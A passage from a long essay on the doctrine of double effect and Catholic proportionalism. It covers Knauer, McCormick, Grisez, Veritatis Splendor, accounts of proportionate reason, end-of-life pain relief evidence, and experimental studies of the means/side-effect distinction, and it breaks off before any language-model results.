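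Their position is clearer than Knauer's, but they cannot establish it just by analysing the word "intention." They need an independent argument that choosing a death as a means is no worse than accepting one. McCormick tried to shift the burden of proof to his opponents. Joseph Boyle had argued that people who intend to kill a fetus set themselves against the good of life, while people who only permit its death do not. McCormick replied that this "asserts what is to be proven." The complaint is fair, since Moschella's more recent version of the argument has the same difficulty, but it doesn't show that Boyle was wrong.

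### Premoral evil

Between 1970 and 1972 Schüller, Louis Janssens, Joseph Fuchs and Peter Chirico extended Knauer's argument about double effect to moral rules in general. They distinguished the harm in an act such as killing from its moral evil. Death is bad for the person who dies, whatever anyone intended, but in their view killing is morally evil only if the killer lacks a proportionate reason. Fuchs called the first kind of badness premoral evil, and Janssens called it ontic evil.

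Spohn (1991), in *Proportionalism*, summarises a 1991 panel at which the American theologian James Walter explained the term "premoral evil". Such evils are "pre" because they exist independently of anyone's will, and "moral" because they are always relevant to a decision, though never decisive by themselves.

Ordinary language already contains pairs of words that fit this distinction, with the premoral evil first and the moral evil second: killing and murder, taking someone's property and theft, saying something false and lying. Knauer thought theologians got confused about other subjects because they lacked such pairs.

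If this is right, it affects much more than double effect. Catholic teaching held that some kinds of act are intrinsically evil, meaning that no reason can ever justify them. The new theory implied that descriptions like "killing" or "contraception" could identify only a premoral evil, and that a proportionate reason could justify causing it. The dispute over contraception gave the theory much of its urgency. Pope Paul VI had reaffirmed the ban in his 1968 encyclical *Humanae Vitae*, and many of the theologians who disagreed with him were looking for a general theory to explain their disagreement.

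The Belgian theologian Janssens wrote that "wherever ontic evil can be lessened it must be lessened." His rule requires people to choose the option with the least ontic, or premoral, evil, even where the traditional doctrine would leave several options open. This brings him closer to consequentialism.

Fuchs, a German Jesuit who taught in Rome, argued that people choose the whole act, including its special circumstances and foreseeable consequences, so we can't judge one part of it separately. Killing in self-defence and killing during a robbery are therefore different acts. As the German theologian Gustav Ermecke reported, Fuchs also distinguished norms that are absolute because they are objective and not arbitrary from norms that are absolute because they hold everywhere and always. Under this distinction, someone can believe in objective moral truth without believing in rules that have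 no exceptions.

McCormick argued that this was less new than it looked. Moralists had long accepted that a proportionate reason could excuse someone from a church law or a positive duty. A Catholic who is ill, for example, may miss Sunday Mass. John Connery, another American Jesuit, replied in *The Teleology of Proportionate Reason* (1983) that moralists had never applied this reasoning to prohibitions such as the one on killing the innocent. He also thought it much easier to decide whether someone is too ill for Mass than to add up all the good and evil in an act.

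### How proportionalists differ from utilitarians

Proportionalists deny that they are utilitarians, and the main difference is in what they weigh. Vacek (1985), in *Proportionalism*, says that values belong not only to an act's results but also to people, relationships, intentions and ways of acting, and that they include honesty, loyalty and fairness. He counts the dishonesty of a lie as bad in itself, whereas a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure will count a lie as bad only if it makes people less happy.

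But Vacek still holds that people should bring about at least "as great a balance of good over evil" as they could in any other way. So whether his view is consequentialist depends on what counts as part of an "outcome". If the act itself counts, as it does for philosophers who "consequentialize" other theories, his view is consequentialist.

The difference in values can still change verdicts. Vacek mentions the case of a sheriff who could save many lives by punishing an innocent person. Some proportionalists answered that this would put the whole justice system at risk. Others said he should impose the penalty if it were very light. An absolutist about justice would refuse regardless of the penalty or the risk to the system.

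Vacek's list of values is broad enough to include the badness of using someone's death as a means. In the commander's case, a proportionalist who gave enough extra weight to intended deaths would rank the terror raid below both factory raids. The theory would then closely resemble the comparative version of double effect. But Schüller and McCormick cannot take this option, because they deny that intending a death is worse than permitting it.

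Proportionalists also have to count everything relevant, because if the balance of good and evil decides whether an act is right, leaving anything out may produce the wrong answer. They did not always count everything. Connery complained in *Catholic Ethics* in 1981 that they tended to compare the evil means with the intended good and pay little attention to other effects.

### Aquinas, Gury and the manuals

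Knauer and Janssens both claimed to be recovering Aquinas's view from the textbooks, or manuals, that had distorted it. Kaczor agrees that the manuals changed the doctrine, but he argues that proportionalism carries those changes further instead of reversing them.

The doctrine first became more central to moral theology. Aquinas discusses self-defence in the 178th of 304 questions on morality in the second part of the *Summa*, as an application of principles he has already explained. Jean-Pierre Gury, whose nineteenth-century manual gave the doctrine its modern form, put it among the foundations of his system, in the second of more than a hundred chapters. Knauer later treated it as the foundation of all morality.

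The meaning of proportion changed too. For Aquinas, proportion limited only how much force a defender may use. Kaczor points out that one man may therefore use necessary force against five attackers, or five hundred, even though five lives are a greater good than one.

Gury required a reason serious enough that no virtue, such as justice or charity, would oblige the agent to hold back. He explained that fairness requires us to prevent harm to our neighbours when we can do so without a proportionately serious loss to ourselves. This compares harms but lets people give their own lives some priority. Twentieth-century manuals dropped that element. In 1949 the American Jesuit Gerald Kelly wrote that the good effect must be important enough to "balance or outweigh" the harmful one. McCormick later said that Kelly would have needed only a few minor steps to become a proportionalist.

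Kaczor places Knauer in this later tradition. Knauer speaks of a contradiction between an act and its purpose, which sounds like Aquinas, but his examples compare effects, such as deaths on the road and deaths from starvation.

The text of the *Summa* also counts against Knauer's reading. As Cavanaugh notes, Aquinas allows that someone can have a good intention and still act disproportionately. Knauer's theory makes that impossible, because on his view anyone who causes disproportionate harm thereby intends it.

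Janssens relied on a different passage, in which Aquinas says that an act's end determines what kind of act it is. Connery replied that, for Aquinas, other things determine this too. A man who steals to pay for adultery commits two wrongs, one because of what he does and the other because of why he does it. A proportionalist can answer that adultery is a poor reason for stealing, so the example is not decisive. Connery's better evidence is that Aquinas accepts Augustine's view that no good end can justify certain acts.

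Kaczor is persuasive about proportion but less so about intention. He observes that Gury gave intention less emphasis than Aquinas had, writing about setting causes in motion rather than intending ends. But Gury kept the means condition, defending it with St Paul's rule against doing evil so that good may come, while Knauer dropped the condition. Proportionalism therefore extends what the manuals said about weighing but breaks with them about means. Melchin, though sympathetic to the new approach, also thought its critics were right to call it a real break with the past.

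### The encyclical and McCormick's reply

By 1990, according to Melchin, most Catholic moral theologians in Europe and North America had rejected the traditional form of the doctrine. In *Veritatis Splendor*, John Paul II (1993) condemned proportionalism by name. He acknowledged that many of these theologians wanted to distance themselves from utilitarianism, and that looking for rational grounds for moral rules was legitimate. But he wrote that weighing foreseeable goods and evils is "not an adequate method" for deciding whether a kind of behaviour is wrong in itself.

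John Paul held instead that the morality of an act depends mainly on its "object," the kind of behaviour a person deliberately chooses. He said we have to look at this choice from the point of view of the person making it, not as a set of physical movements. In his view, some objects are intrinsically evil, "always and per se," whatever the agent's further intentions or the circumstances. He took from Aquinas the example of someone who robs to feed the poor. The further aim is good, but the person has still chosen robbery. John Paul also doubted that anyone could measure all the effects of an act.

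McCormick (1994) replies in *Some Early Reactions to Veritatis Splendor* that the encyclical attacks a position nobody holds. John Paul had accused proportionalists of using good intentions to justify morally wrong acts. McCormick answered, "If an act is morally wrong, nothing can justify it." Proportionalists agree with John Paul that murder and theft are always wrong, but disagree with him about which killings are murders, and so about what belongs in the description of an act's object.

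McCormick gives the example of lying, which some moralists define as telling any deliberate falsehood and others as telling a falsehood to someone who has a right to the truth. Both groups can agree that lying is always wrong, but they will disagree about whether someone may tell a falsehood to protect an important secret, and whether doing so is lying. McCormick added that the tradition itself had defined theft as taking property against the owner's *reasonable* will, so a starving person who takes food is not a thief.

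This is a good reply to the charge that proportionalists excuse acts they know to be wrong, but it does not answer everything in the encyclical. John Paul also rejected the claim that we can never call a specific kind of choice wrong without considering the agent's further intention or all the foreseeable consequences. Fuchs included those consequences in the object of the act, and Vacek refused to call any class of acts absolutely wrong independently of the agent and circumstances. Both seem to hold the view that John Paul rejected.

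Connery had already seen in 1983 that if the object includes the proportionate reason, proportionalists can say that some acts are wrong because of their object, but the claim then has little content. "Murder is always wrong" is true by definition if murder means unjust killing. A more useful test is whether it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, since that description does not already define the killing as unjust. Connery doubted that McCormick would accept such a rule. The theologian Lisa Sowle Cahill thought Catholic theologians hardly disagreed about it.

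McCormick also had to say where an act ends and a further motive begins. The philosopher Russell Hittinger argued that if the reason for an act can change what act it is, people could redescribe abortion as population control, or killing as a way to bring about world peace. McCormick replied that the abortion and the killing are complete acts with a further motive, whereas removing a kidney from a living donor is part of a single act of transplantation. He admitted that he knew no way to settle such questions except by appealing to experience.

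This resembles the closeness problem, but it concerns the benefit rather than the harm. Foot's cavers left the man's death out of their description of what they intended. A terror bomber could instead include the good he hopes for and describe his act as ending a war. McCormick would surely reject that description, but his appeal to experience doesn't explain why the transplant's benefit is part of the act and the bomber's is not.

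### After *Veritatis Splendor*

The Catholic Church has kept the four conditions. *The Principle of Double Effect within Catholic Moral Theology* (Noia, 2017) describes how the Church uses them to distinguish euthanasia from palliative sedation, in which doctors sedate dying patients to relieve their suffering. Cataldo's 2022 article in *Health Care Ethics USA* defends their use in medicine. The foreword to *Splendor of Truth*, a recent edition of the encyclical, describes proportionalism as a theory that was "all the rage" in the writer's student days.

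Knauer was still defending his theory in 2003, when he published *Das Prinzip der Doppelwirkung als Grundprinzip der Ethik* ("The Principle of Double Effect as the Basic Principle of Ethics"). He died in 2024. Theologians still discuss his work. *Die Neuinterpretation der Lehre von den fontes moralitatis bei Peter Knauer* (2020) presents his theory as a response to the unsolved problem of how to separate an act's object from its intention and circumstances.

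The encyclical settled the Church's teaching but left open how to weigh goods against evils. At the 1991 panel, the theologian Jean Porter said that proportionalists had proposed at least six standards for comparing them and had not developed any systematically. McCormick pointed out that the proportionalists' opponents also need a standard, because the traditional doctrine requires a proportionate reason too.

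## What a proportionate reason could be, if not a sum

Some theologians who rejected proportionalism deny that goods and evils share a common scale. They still have to explain what makes a reason proportionate, and have tried to do so without such a scale.

Philosophers and theologians understand the proportionality condition in roughly four ways, which many writers combine.

| Account | What the agent has to ask |
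|---|---|
| Net benefit | Is the good effect at least as great as the harm? |
| Necessity | Does the act cause more harm than its purpose requires? |
| Fairness | Would I accept this harm if it fell on me or on people I care about? |
| Restricted or weighted comparison | Do the goods that count justify the harm, given how certain and how close it is and what duties I have? |

### Benefit against harm

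The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people usually take the proportionality condition to require a benefit large enough to offset the harm. An act can pass this net-benefit test even if another act would produce a larger surplus of good over harm, whereas a consequentialist would require the act with the largest surplus.

The comparison is easiest when the same kind of good is on both sides. Giebel (2016), in *Double Effect and Ethical End-of-Life Care*, discusses Gianna Beretta Molla, a doctor who developed a dangerous growth on her uterus while pregnant. A hysterectomy would probably have saved her but killed the child. Removing only the growth would spare the child but was likely to cause Molla serious complications. Giebel thinks the doctrine permitted either operation, since each aimed to save one life at the risk or cost of another, but ruled out abortion as an intended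 killing. Molla had only the growth removed, and died a week after the birth.

Different kinds of good are harder to compare. In *Intending to avoid the treatment burdens only*, Arima (2025) imagines a 73-year-old man with kidney failure who refuses dialysis because he doesn't want the hospital visits. In a study of patients aged 70 or over, those who chose dialysis lived a median of 4.3 years after considering it, and those who declined it lived 2.4 years. The man agrees that two more years would be very valuable. Arima still thinks the man's refusal can satisfy the proportionality condition, but that a diabetic's refusal of a life-saving amputation of dead toes does not.

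Arima admits that these comparisons require a value judgment. Daniel Sulmasy, a doctor and ethicist whom Arima criticises, thinks that avoiding the burdens of treatment seldom makes up for a shorter life. The two could agree about every medical fact and still disagree about the man on dialysis, because they have no agreed way to measure hospital visits against years of life.

Kockler (2007), in *The Principle of Double Effect and Proportionate Reason*, traces part of the difficulty to the mathematical sound of "outweigh," especially when the bad effect is a death. He lists six criteria that the theologian James Walter collected for deciding whether a reason is proportionate. Only one is that the good outweighs the evil, and another is that the means should cause no more harm than necessary.

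### Force against purpose

Germain Grisez thinks this second criterion is what Aquinas meant by proportion. In his textbook *Christian Moral Principles*, under the question *Do proportionalists respond successfully to criticism?*, he describes a shop owner who fires a shotgun at two robbers. The owner could aim at their legs or their heads, and believes either would stop them. If he aims at their heads, he breaks Aquinas's rule. This judgment doesn't require comparing the robbers' lives with the owner's, because applying the rule means comparing the force with its purpose.

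Cataldo connects this rule with intention. If a defender uses more force than he needs, that is evidence that he intended the death rather than merely accepted it. The evidence isn't conclusive, since fear can also make people use too much force, but the connection explains why Aquinas discussed excessive violence in an article about what defenders intend.

Necessity is easier to apply than net benefit because the agent compares ways of achieving one purpose, not different goods. But it can't be the whole condition. If a shop owner could stop a boy from running off with a bar of chocolate only by shooting him, the shooting would be necessary for that purpose and still plainly wrong. Grisez avoids this result by saying that Aquinas considered self-defence justifiable on other grounds. We can therefore use necessity to decide how much force is permissible only after we have established in some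 other way that the purpose is worth using such force.

*The last low whispers revisited* (Lee, 2026) sets out Sulmasy's nine conditions for applying the doctrine. The last condition requires that the means be proportionate to the end and that the potential benefits be proportionate to the potential harms. The second requirement brings back the comparison that Grisez wanted to avoid.

### The argument from incommensurable goods

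Grisez believes that this comparison is usually impossible. Moschella, who defends his theory, says that the standard trolley problems hide the difficulty by describing the potential victims only as numbers. The argument that she and Grisez share can be set out like this:

1. Basic human goods, such as life, knowledge and friendship, are good in different ways, and no common unit measures them all.
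2. Whenever someone has a real choice, each option offers some good that the others do not.
3. Without a common unit, nobody can add up the goods and harms in such options.
4. So nobody can settle a real choice by showing that one option contains the greatest sum of good.
5. The proportionality condition is supposed to guide real choices, so it cannot require such a sum.

In one of Grisez's examples, a couple is deciding whether to have a leisurely family breakfast on Thanksgiving morning or get the children up and dressed for a special church service. It is hard to believe that one morning contains measurably more good than the other, or that the parents would find a difference by thinking harder.

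Moschella also supports the first two premises with an argument about free choice. If all goods could be measured on a single scale, the best option would offer everything the others did and more. The others would then lose their rational appeal, leaving nothing to choose between. This argument is less convincing than the Thanksgiving example. People often choose what they believe is the worse option, as smokers do, and a consequentialist can say that such a choice is bad but still free.

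Many comparisons remain possible under this argument. Moschella quotes the philosopher John Finnis, who accepts that killing is worse than wounding, and that we can compare a happy village five minutes before a hurricane with the same village five minutes after it. He denies only that we can measure options against each other when more than one has some intelligible appeal.

The third premise is the weakest. We have no unit that measures both friendship and health, but nearly everyone would agree that missing one call from a friend is a smaller loss than losing both legs. If people can compare losses without a unit, the proportionality condition could require them to do this in clear cases and leave unclear cases to their discretion.

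Moschella would explain the clear cases differently. Suppose you are playing golf and see a child drowning in a pond on the course. On her account, you still have an intelligible reason to finish the game, since play is a basic good. But the Golden Rule, that you should treat others as you would want them to treat you, gives you a conclusive reason to stop, and that reason does not depend on the child's life outweighing the game on any scale.

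But if the child had only dropped a toy in the pond, you could probably play on. The same rule applies in both cases, and the difference is how much the child stands to lose. Grisez answers that people learn from their emotions and spontaneous desires what they do not want done to them, and that they use fairness to decide how to treat others in light of this. This removes the need for an objective scale of goods, but people still make the comparison, now by imagining how they would feel.

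### McCormick's challenge

McCormick thought some weighing was unavoidable. *Christian Moral Principles* quotes his argument that in a conflict we should choose the lesser evil, because the only alternative is to choose the greater, which is "patently absurd." Grisez would reply that this assumes we can tell which evil is the lesser. If the two have no common measure, we can refuse to call either one the lesser without committing ourselves to choosing the greater.

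McCormick's better argument was that his opponents need a standard of proportion too. If proportionalists are "measuring the unmeasurable," he asked, what are defenders of the traditional doctrine doing?

Grisez concedes that traditional moralists perhaps sometimes slipped into proportionalism without noticing, but he thinks they often meant something else by "proportionate reason". For example, a doctor may be willing to give his patients a treatment with harsh side effects that he would not approve for his own family. He does not intend the side effects or use them as a means of curing anyone. But he lacks a proportionate reason because he is partial, and we can see this without measuring the treatment's benefits and harms.

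The older textbooks give Grisez some support. He cites one from 1947 that used justice, charity and piety (here, duty to family or country) to decide whether a reason was proportionate. Another, from 1956, suggested asking which virtue someone would violate by willing the bad effect rather than merely accepting it. But Kelly, who belonged to the same tradition, compared the two effects directly.

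McCormick also argued that people do compare incommensurable goods. When a country goes to war for its freedom, its people show they are willing to sacrifice lives for liberty. "Somehow or other, in fear and trembling, we commensurate," he wrote. Grisez agrees that people rank the two goods for themselves by choosing, but says a method of moral judgment should let them work out whether they may go to war before they decide to go. If they decide first and then cite their decision as proof that liberty was worth more, they are rationalising.

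This is a strong reply, and McCormick's next suggestion, that people make goods more comparable through their commitments and vocations, only partly answers it. Grisez agrees, but says that a commitment works as a moral principle and not as a measurement. A man wondering whether to leave his wife for his young secretary can settle the matter by keeping his marriage vow, without finding out which relationship would contain more good.

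McCormick finally appealed to moral instinct, which he considered a more reliable guide to proportion than argument. Grisez answered that proportionalists had promised a rational alternative to Church teaching and were now asking people to trust theologians' intuitions. The criticism is fair, but it applies at least partly to Grisez too, because the doctor's reluctance to treat his family is also a spontaneous reaction. Grisez uses such reactions as material for a test of impartiality, whereas McCormick lets them decide directly whether a harm is proportionate.

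### Proportion as fairness

Moschella builds a complete account out of Grisez's answer. On her version of the doctrine, people may accept a harm they may not intend if and only if accepting it violates no other moral norm. She admits this may not look like a proportionality condition, but says it is equivalent to requiring "proportionate moral reasons."

When the benefit and the harm fall on different people, the relevant norm is usually the Golden Rule. Moschella considers an air force that could bomb a tiny munitions factory in a crowded city, where the factory has no particular strategic importance. She suggests the commanders ask whether they would still bomb it if the people living nearby were their own citizens, or if it stood next to a camp holding their own captured soldiers. If they would not, the raid is unfair.

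She treats the case of pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley in the same way. Like Grisez, she has a narrow view of intention, so she thinks that whoever pushes him intends to block the trolley with the man's body and does not intend his death. The push is wrong because it is unfair to force this on him. If he jumps voluntarily, he heroically accepts his death as a side effect and does nothing wrong, unless jumping is unfair to people who depend on him.

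Fairness does not require people to be impartial about everything. Moschella thinks they may give some priority to themselves and their families, for whom they have special responsibility. What people owe others also depends on their job. Grisez says that firefighters must try to fight fires in ways that minimise loss of life, even if another way would be easier, because saving lives is their duty (in his textbook, under the question *What is the difference between voluntariness in choosing and in accepting foreseen consequences*).

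The test detects partiality well but often fails to detect recklessness. A doctor who loves experimental drugs might give his own children the same dangerous treatment he gives his patients. A fanatical commander might sincerely be willing to bomb his own city to destroy the tiny factory. Both would pass a test based only on what they would accept. Moschella calls the Golden Rule a helpful device for finding unfairness, so she can say these men apply it badly. But she would then need some other reason for saying they accept too much harm.

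Fairness between people also can't explain why a doctor shouldn't treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, because the same patient gets the relief and the harm. For conflicts between goods in one person's life, Moschella relies on a "vocation principle," under which people should rank goods in light of their reasonable commitments. This might help a novelist decide whether to take a painkiller that makes it hard to write. But nearly every patient has a good reason to refuse a fatal remedy for kidney stones, whatever their vocation. The obvious explanation is that death is far worse for the patient than the pain.

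### One against five, and one against a million

Moschella says that in the ordinary trolley case, if we know nothing about the six people involved, there is no real choice to make. Turning the trolley towards the one gives us all the value of saving one life "plus more," so the alternative has no appeal to anyone thinking clearly. The numbers are no longer enough to decide the case once we learn, for instance, that the one is our eight-year-old daughter or that the five are escaped murderers.

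But saving the five does not preserve what the one man will lose. He is a different person from each of them, whether or not we know his name, so sparing him still offers something that saving them does not. Moschella can say that there is no choice only by summing the lives on each side as equal amounts of a single good, though that is a natural way to think about strangers.

Moschella's reasoning may also permit too much. It seems to allow Foot's hospital to make the gas that saves five patients but kills one. To agree with Foot that this is wrong, Moschella would have to find a norm that forbids making the gas but permits turning the trolley.

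The Golden Rule alone does not settle the trolley case. If you imagine yourself as the one man, you want the trolley left alone. If you imagine yourself as any of the five, you want someone to turn it. The rule provides no way to decide between these claims. One solution is to let equal claims cancel out. The one man's claim cancels the claim of one of the five, which leaves four claims in favour of turning the trolley. Frances Kamm has defended this kind of reasoning for choices about whom to rescue. It uses numbers to compare people's claims, without adding up the value of their lives.

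This method gives the same answer whether the trolley threatens two people or a million, so it can't explain why the case for turning it seems so much stronger when it threatens a million. That difference in strength matters when there is also a reason not to turn the trolley. Suppose a parent may let the trolley hit five strangers to spare her daughter, because fairness permits some partiality towards one's children. Now suppose the trolley is carrying a bomb that will kill a million people unless she turns it. It is very hard to believe that fairness still permits her to leave it alone. Moschella says people may favour their families "up to a point," and only the number of people who will die has changed between the two cases, so that point must depend at least partly on numbers.

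Her factory example also depends on them, because she has to tell us that the factory is tiny and the city densely populated. If the commanders imagine their own citizens living near the factory, their answer will depend on how many would die and how much the raid would shorten the war.

So the fairness account needs numbers, but it doesn't need a common unit for measuring the value of life, knowledge and friendship. Someone can ask how many people a raid will kill, and whether its planners would accept that many deaths among their own people, without a theory of total value. This is an alternative to adding up all the goods and harms, but it still requires judgments about how much harm is too much.

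### Which goods count, and how much each harm counts

Another way to avoid a simple sum is to leave some goods out. In a 2005 article on proportionality in war, the philosopher Thomas Hurka argued that only certain benefits can help justify the harm a war causes. Stopping an aggressor counts, but lifting the economy out of a depression does not, even though the Second World War did so and the benefit was large. He did not restrict harms in the same way, so damage to the economy still counts against a war.

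Kamm has a similar idea about small benefits. Suppose you can save only one of two strangers, and saving the second would leave enough medicine to cure someone else's sore throat. She thinks the sore throat should not settle who lives, because curing it is a real benefit but too small to be relevant when a life is at stake on each side.

Suppose a raid will kill 20 civilians, save 15 people, and make 100,000 others slightly richer. On the net benefit account, the raid might be proportionate if the gain in wealth is large enough. If only the lives count, saving 15 people has to justify the 20 deaths on its own, and it almost certainly doesn't.

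A comparison can also give different weights to different harms. The five factors that Cataldo lists from the Catholic manuals could supply these weights. Certainty is easy to include in a calculation, since a 50% chance of 20 deaths can count as 10 expected deaths. Others, such as closeness and the agent's duty, need some additional weight.

One could write the condition as G ≥ w × p × H, where G is the total of the relevant goods, p is the probability of the harm and H is its size. The weight w would be larger when the harm is closer to the act or when the agent has a special duty to prevent it. Suppose a raid will save 25 people and has a 50% chance of killing 20 civilians. If w is 1, the raid passes, because 25 is more than the 10 expected deaths. If w is 3 because the commander has a special duty to protect the civilians, the expected deaths count as 30 and the raid fails.

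Cataldo gives no values for w, and any would be difficult to find. Some duties may not work like multipliers. A bodyguard who endangers his client to save two strangers has arguably broken his duty, and we would not usually ask whether the client's life counted for 1.9 or 2.1 others.

A weighted comparison fits our judgments better than simple net benefit because it can include so many moral distinctions. But whoever chooses the goods and the weights must already have views about what people owe each other, so the formula only records moral reasoning done beforehand. Hurka, for example, leaves out economic benefits because people killed in a war could reasonably object to others justifying their deaths by higher wages.

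### The objection that other principles do the work

This leads to an objection that Nancy Davis made in 1984 and Alison McIntyre in 2001. McIntyre also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that summarises it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The proportionality condition requires only that there be a sufficient reason for causing the harm.
2. To find out whether a reason is sufficient, we need more specific principles, for example about consent, self-defence or the conduct of war.
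3. Once we have stated those principles, they explain by themselves why the act is permissible.
4. So the doctrine does not explain why the act is permissible.

According to this objection, the doctrine's standard examples have little in common except that they are all exceptions to a general ban on causing death. The encyclopedia suggests a historical reason why they seem to belong together. If you begin with an absolute ban on causing death, then self-defence, risky surgery, and pain relief that hastens death all look forbidden. You can permit them all by restricting the ban to intentional killing and calling these deaths side effects, but it doesn't follow that they are all permissible for the same reason.

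Murphy (2013), in *The Principle of Double Effect*, quotes a related complaint by the philosopher Gerard Hughes that the doctrine provides no "decision procedure" for difficult cases and no satisfactory defence of what someone did in them. Murphy thinks such criticisms rest partly on misunderstandings of intention and of the doctrine's purpose. He agrees with Suzanne Uniacke that the doctrine is not itself the source of any moral prohibition, and suggests that it might be better called a strategy for reasoning than a principle.

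Moschella's version of the doctrine comes close to accepting the objection. If people may accept a side effect whenever doing so violates no other norm, then those other norms determine which side effects they may accept. She would reply that nobody should expect to understand the doctrine apart from the moral theory it belongs to, and that critics who treat it as self-sufficient misrepresent it. Cataldo similarly says that the doctrine was never meant to be a comprehensive moral principle.

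Both replies leave the doctrine with a smaller role that is still useful to an absolutist. Under the doctrine, a ban on intentional killing does not automatically forbid an act that kills as a side effect, so people should consider the reasons for and against that act. But the doctrine can play this role only if intention affects what people may do, and even then people need other principles to answer the hardest question about side effects.

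### Pain relief for the dying

Pain relief is a good test of the objection. The encyclopedia points out that several other facts make the usual morphine example seem acceptable: the patient is terminally ill and close to death, the pain is severe, and the patient or a representative has agreed to the treatment.

Consent is the hardest of these to fit into the proportionality condition. Suppose two patients have the same illness and the same pain, and a drug would relieve the pain but shorten each patient's life by a day. One asks for it. The other refuses because her son is flying in tomorrow and she wants to see him. A doctor who gave it to her anyway would wrong her, even if he sincerely judged that relief was worth more than the day. The main reason is that the decision belongs to her, and counting her wish to see her son as an extra harm would miss that.

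Lee defends a principle that makes this explicit, on which doctors may sometimes intentionally remove a part or function of a patient if the patient consents and this is the least harmful way to benefit them overall. He uses it to argue, against Sulmasy, that doctors may intentionally sedate someone to relieve otherwise untreatable suffering. The principle's conditions of necessity and net benefit are familiar accounts of proportion, but consent is a separate requirement.

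If the patient wants to die sooner, death may be a benefit rather than a harm, in which case the doctrine does not apply. Kendal (2024), in *How the Doctrine of Double Effect Rhetoric Harms Patients*, objects to the assumption that death is an evil for people who seek assisted dying. Giebel defends the assumption by arguing that death removes the possibility of every other earthly good. She accepts that a person's circumstances can be very bad, but distinguishes them from the value of the life itself.

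The example also assumes that morphine hastens death. Kendal still describes the painkillers that doctors gave terminally ill patients as "known to hasten death." The evidence does not support this for properly adjusted doses in the last days of life. In *Is regular systemic opioid analgesia associated with shorter survival in adult patients with cancer?*, Boland, Ziegler and colleagues (2015) reviewed the studies and concluded that opioids such as morphine do not appear to affect survival at the end of life.

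A later review, Boland's *Effect of Opioids on Survival in Patients with Cancer* (2022), describes weaknesses in those studies. It reports that 13 studies of people in their last days or weeks had mixed results, with some linking higher doses to shorter survival, some to longer survival, and others finding no link. Most used poor methods. In the best of the 13, patients on the lowest doses lived for 27 days on average, and those on slightly higher doses for 12. If the drug were killing people, one would expect survival to keep falling as doses rose further, but it did not. Patients who needed very little morphine may have been less ill.

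The evidence is less clear for people with months or years to live. Six of seven studies in Boland's review linked opioids or rising doses to shorter survival, but none could show that the drugs were the cause. Aggressive cancers tend to be more painful, so the sickest patients may get the most morphine. In a later study of 1,739 adults with advanced cancer, those on opioids had a 59% higher risk of death. After the researchers adjusted for a marker of inflammation, the increase fell to 38%. Boland recommends that doctors keep prescribing opioids for cancer pain while researchers look for the cause.

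Evidence about sedation has the same limits. *Palliative Sedation* (2022), a narrative review drawing on experience in Switzerland, found no study in which sedation shortened life, but notes that randomised trials would be unethical. A 2026 systematic review, *Propofol for palliative sedation*, found no statistically significant differences in survival between sedated and unsedated patients. It also warns that sedated patients are usually sicker to begin with, so these comparisons cannot show whether sedation affects survival. Lee calls it controversial whether responsible sedation ever hastens death.

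These findings do not make opioids safe for every purpose. *Opioids for the palliation of symptoms in people with serious respiratory illness*, a review and meta-analysis, found that the drugs eased breathlessness during laboratory exercise but not in daily life. Patients at home had more nausea, constipation and drowsiness, and the studies recorded serious adverse events, including deaths. Even with good intentions, a doctor who prescribes opioids for breathlessness at home may lack a proportionate reason, because the expected benefit may not occur.

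The doctrine's best-known medical example, pain relief that hastens death, probably describes a conflict that good doctors rarely face when treating pain in the last days of life. If the right dose is not expected to shorten life, they do not need a special principle to justify giving it. Believing in the conflict can harm patients. *Attitudes, beliefs, and practices toward end-of-life care among physicians in sub-Saharan Africa* found that 83% of the physicians surveyed agreed that it is occasionally appropriate to give pain relief even if it may hasten death, but 75% said that clinicians give too little pain medication for fear of hastening death.

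Doctors face a real choice when they consider sedating a patient until death, because the patient loses consciousness even if sedation does not shorten life. *Should Terminal Sedation Be Expanded to Individuals Who Choose to Die* (2026) estimates that 12–18% of dying patients worldwide receive some level of sedation, and reports that people use the doctrine to justify restricting terminal sedation to the last two weeks of life. This limit makes sense if the aim is to reduce how much life or consciousness a patient might lose. But a patient with two months to live may be in just as much pain as one with two weeks, and has longer to endure it. None of the doctrine's four conditions implies a two-week limit, so doctors who defend it need a reason from outside the doctrine.

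## How people and language models apply the distinction

Many arguments for the doctrine start from claims about what people think, for example that they consider it wrong to push someone in front of a trolley but permissible to throw the switch. Psychologists have tested these claims on tens of thousands of people. More recently, researchers have tested language models on the same cases.

### Using someone and pushing them

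In an experiment that Marc Hauser and colleagues published in 2007, 85% of participants said that throwing the switch was permissible, but only 12% said the same about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Different people judged each case, so nobody was trying to give consistent answers. The means condition could explain the gap, since the man on the footbridge is the means of saving the five, but so could the fact that the agent has to shove him.

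Hauser's team therefore tested a pair of cases without any pushing, both on Thomson's looped track. In one, only the body of the man on the loop can stop the trolley from reaching the five. In the other, a heavy object behind him would stop it anyway, so his death is a side effect. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May 2017) compares the results with those of three other studies, one each by John Mikhail, Zimmerman and May. The figures are the percentages of participants who thought turning the trolley was permissible.

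| Study | The man's body stops the trolley | The object behind him stops it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mikhail | 48% | 62% |
| Hauser and colleagues | 56% | 72% |
| Zimmerman | 89% | 89% |
| May | 77% | 77% |

The difference is modest in the first two studies and absent in the others. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* suggests that one reason is that participants can easily see the man's death as part of the plan, since whoever turns the trolley knows it will hit him before it reaches the object.

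In 2006 Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Hauser had each participant rate harms caused as a means and harms caused as a side effect on a scale, in cases without physical contact. Participants judged harm as a means to be worse, but Feltz and May calculated the difference as only 0.29 standard deviations, so the two sets of ratings largely overlapped.

Joshua Greene and colleagues (2009) tried to separate the use of a victim as a means from "personal force," roughly the force of the agent's own muscles. For example, someone who pulls a lever to drop a man through a trapdoor can use him as a means without pushing him. Feltz and May calculate that, in Greene's comparison, harm as a means and harm as a side effect got almost identical ratings without contact, but the ratings differed by 0.58 standard deviations with contact.

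The meta-analysis combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. When each participant rated both kinds of harm, the average difference between the ratings was 0.71 standard deviations in studies with personal contact and 0.24 in studies without it. When different people rated each kind, the differences were 0.99 and 0.41.

In studies that asked for a yes-or-no verdict and involved no contact, the odds of approving a harm were about 2.2 times as high when it was a side effect rather than a means, which is roughly the difference between 74% and 56% approval. For studies with contact, Feltz and May give an odds ratio of 19, but this probably comes from a misprint. They base it on a log odds ratio of 2.97, which lies outside their reported confidence interval of 1.50 to 2.45. A value of 1.97 would fit the interval and give an odds ratio of about 7.

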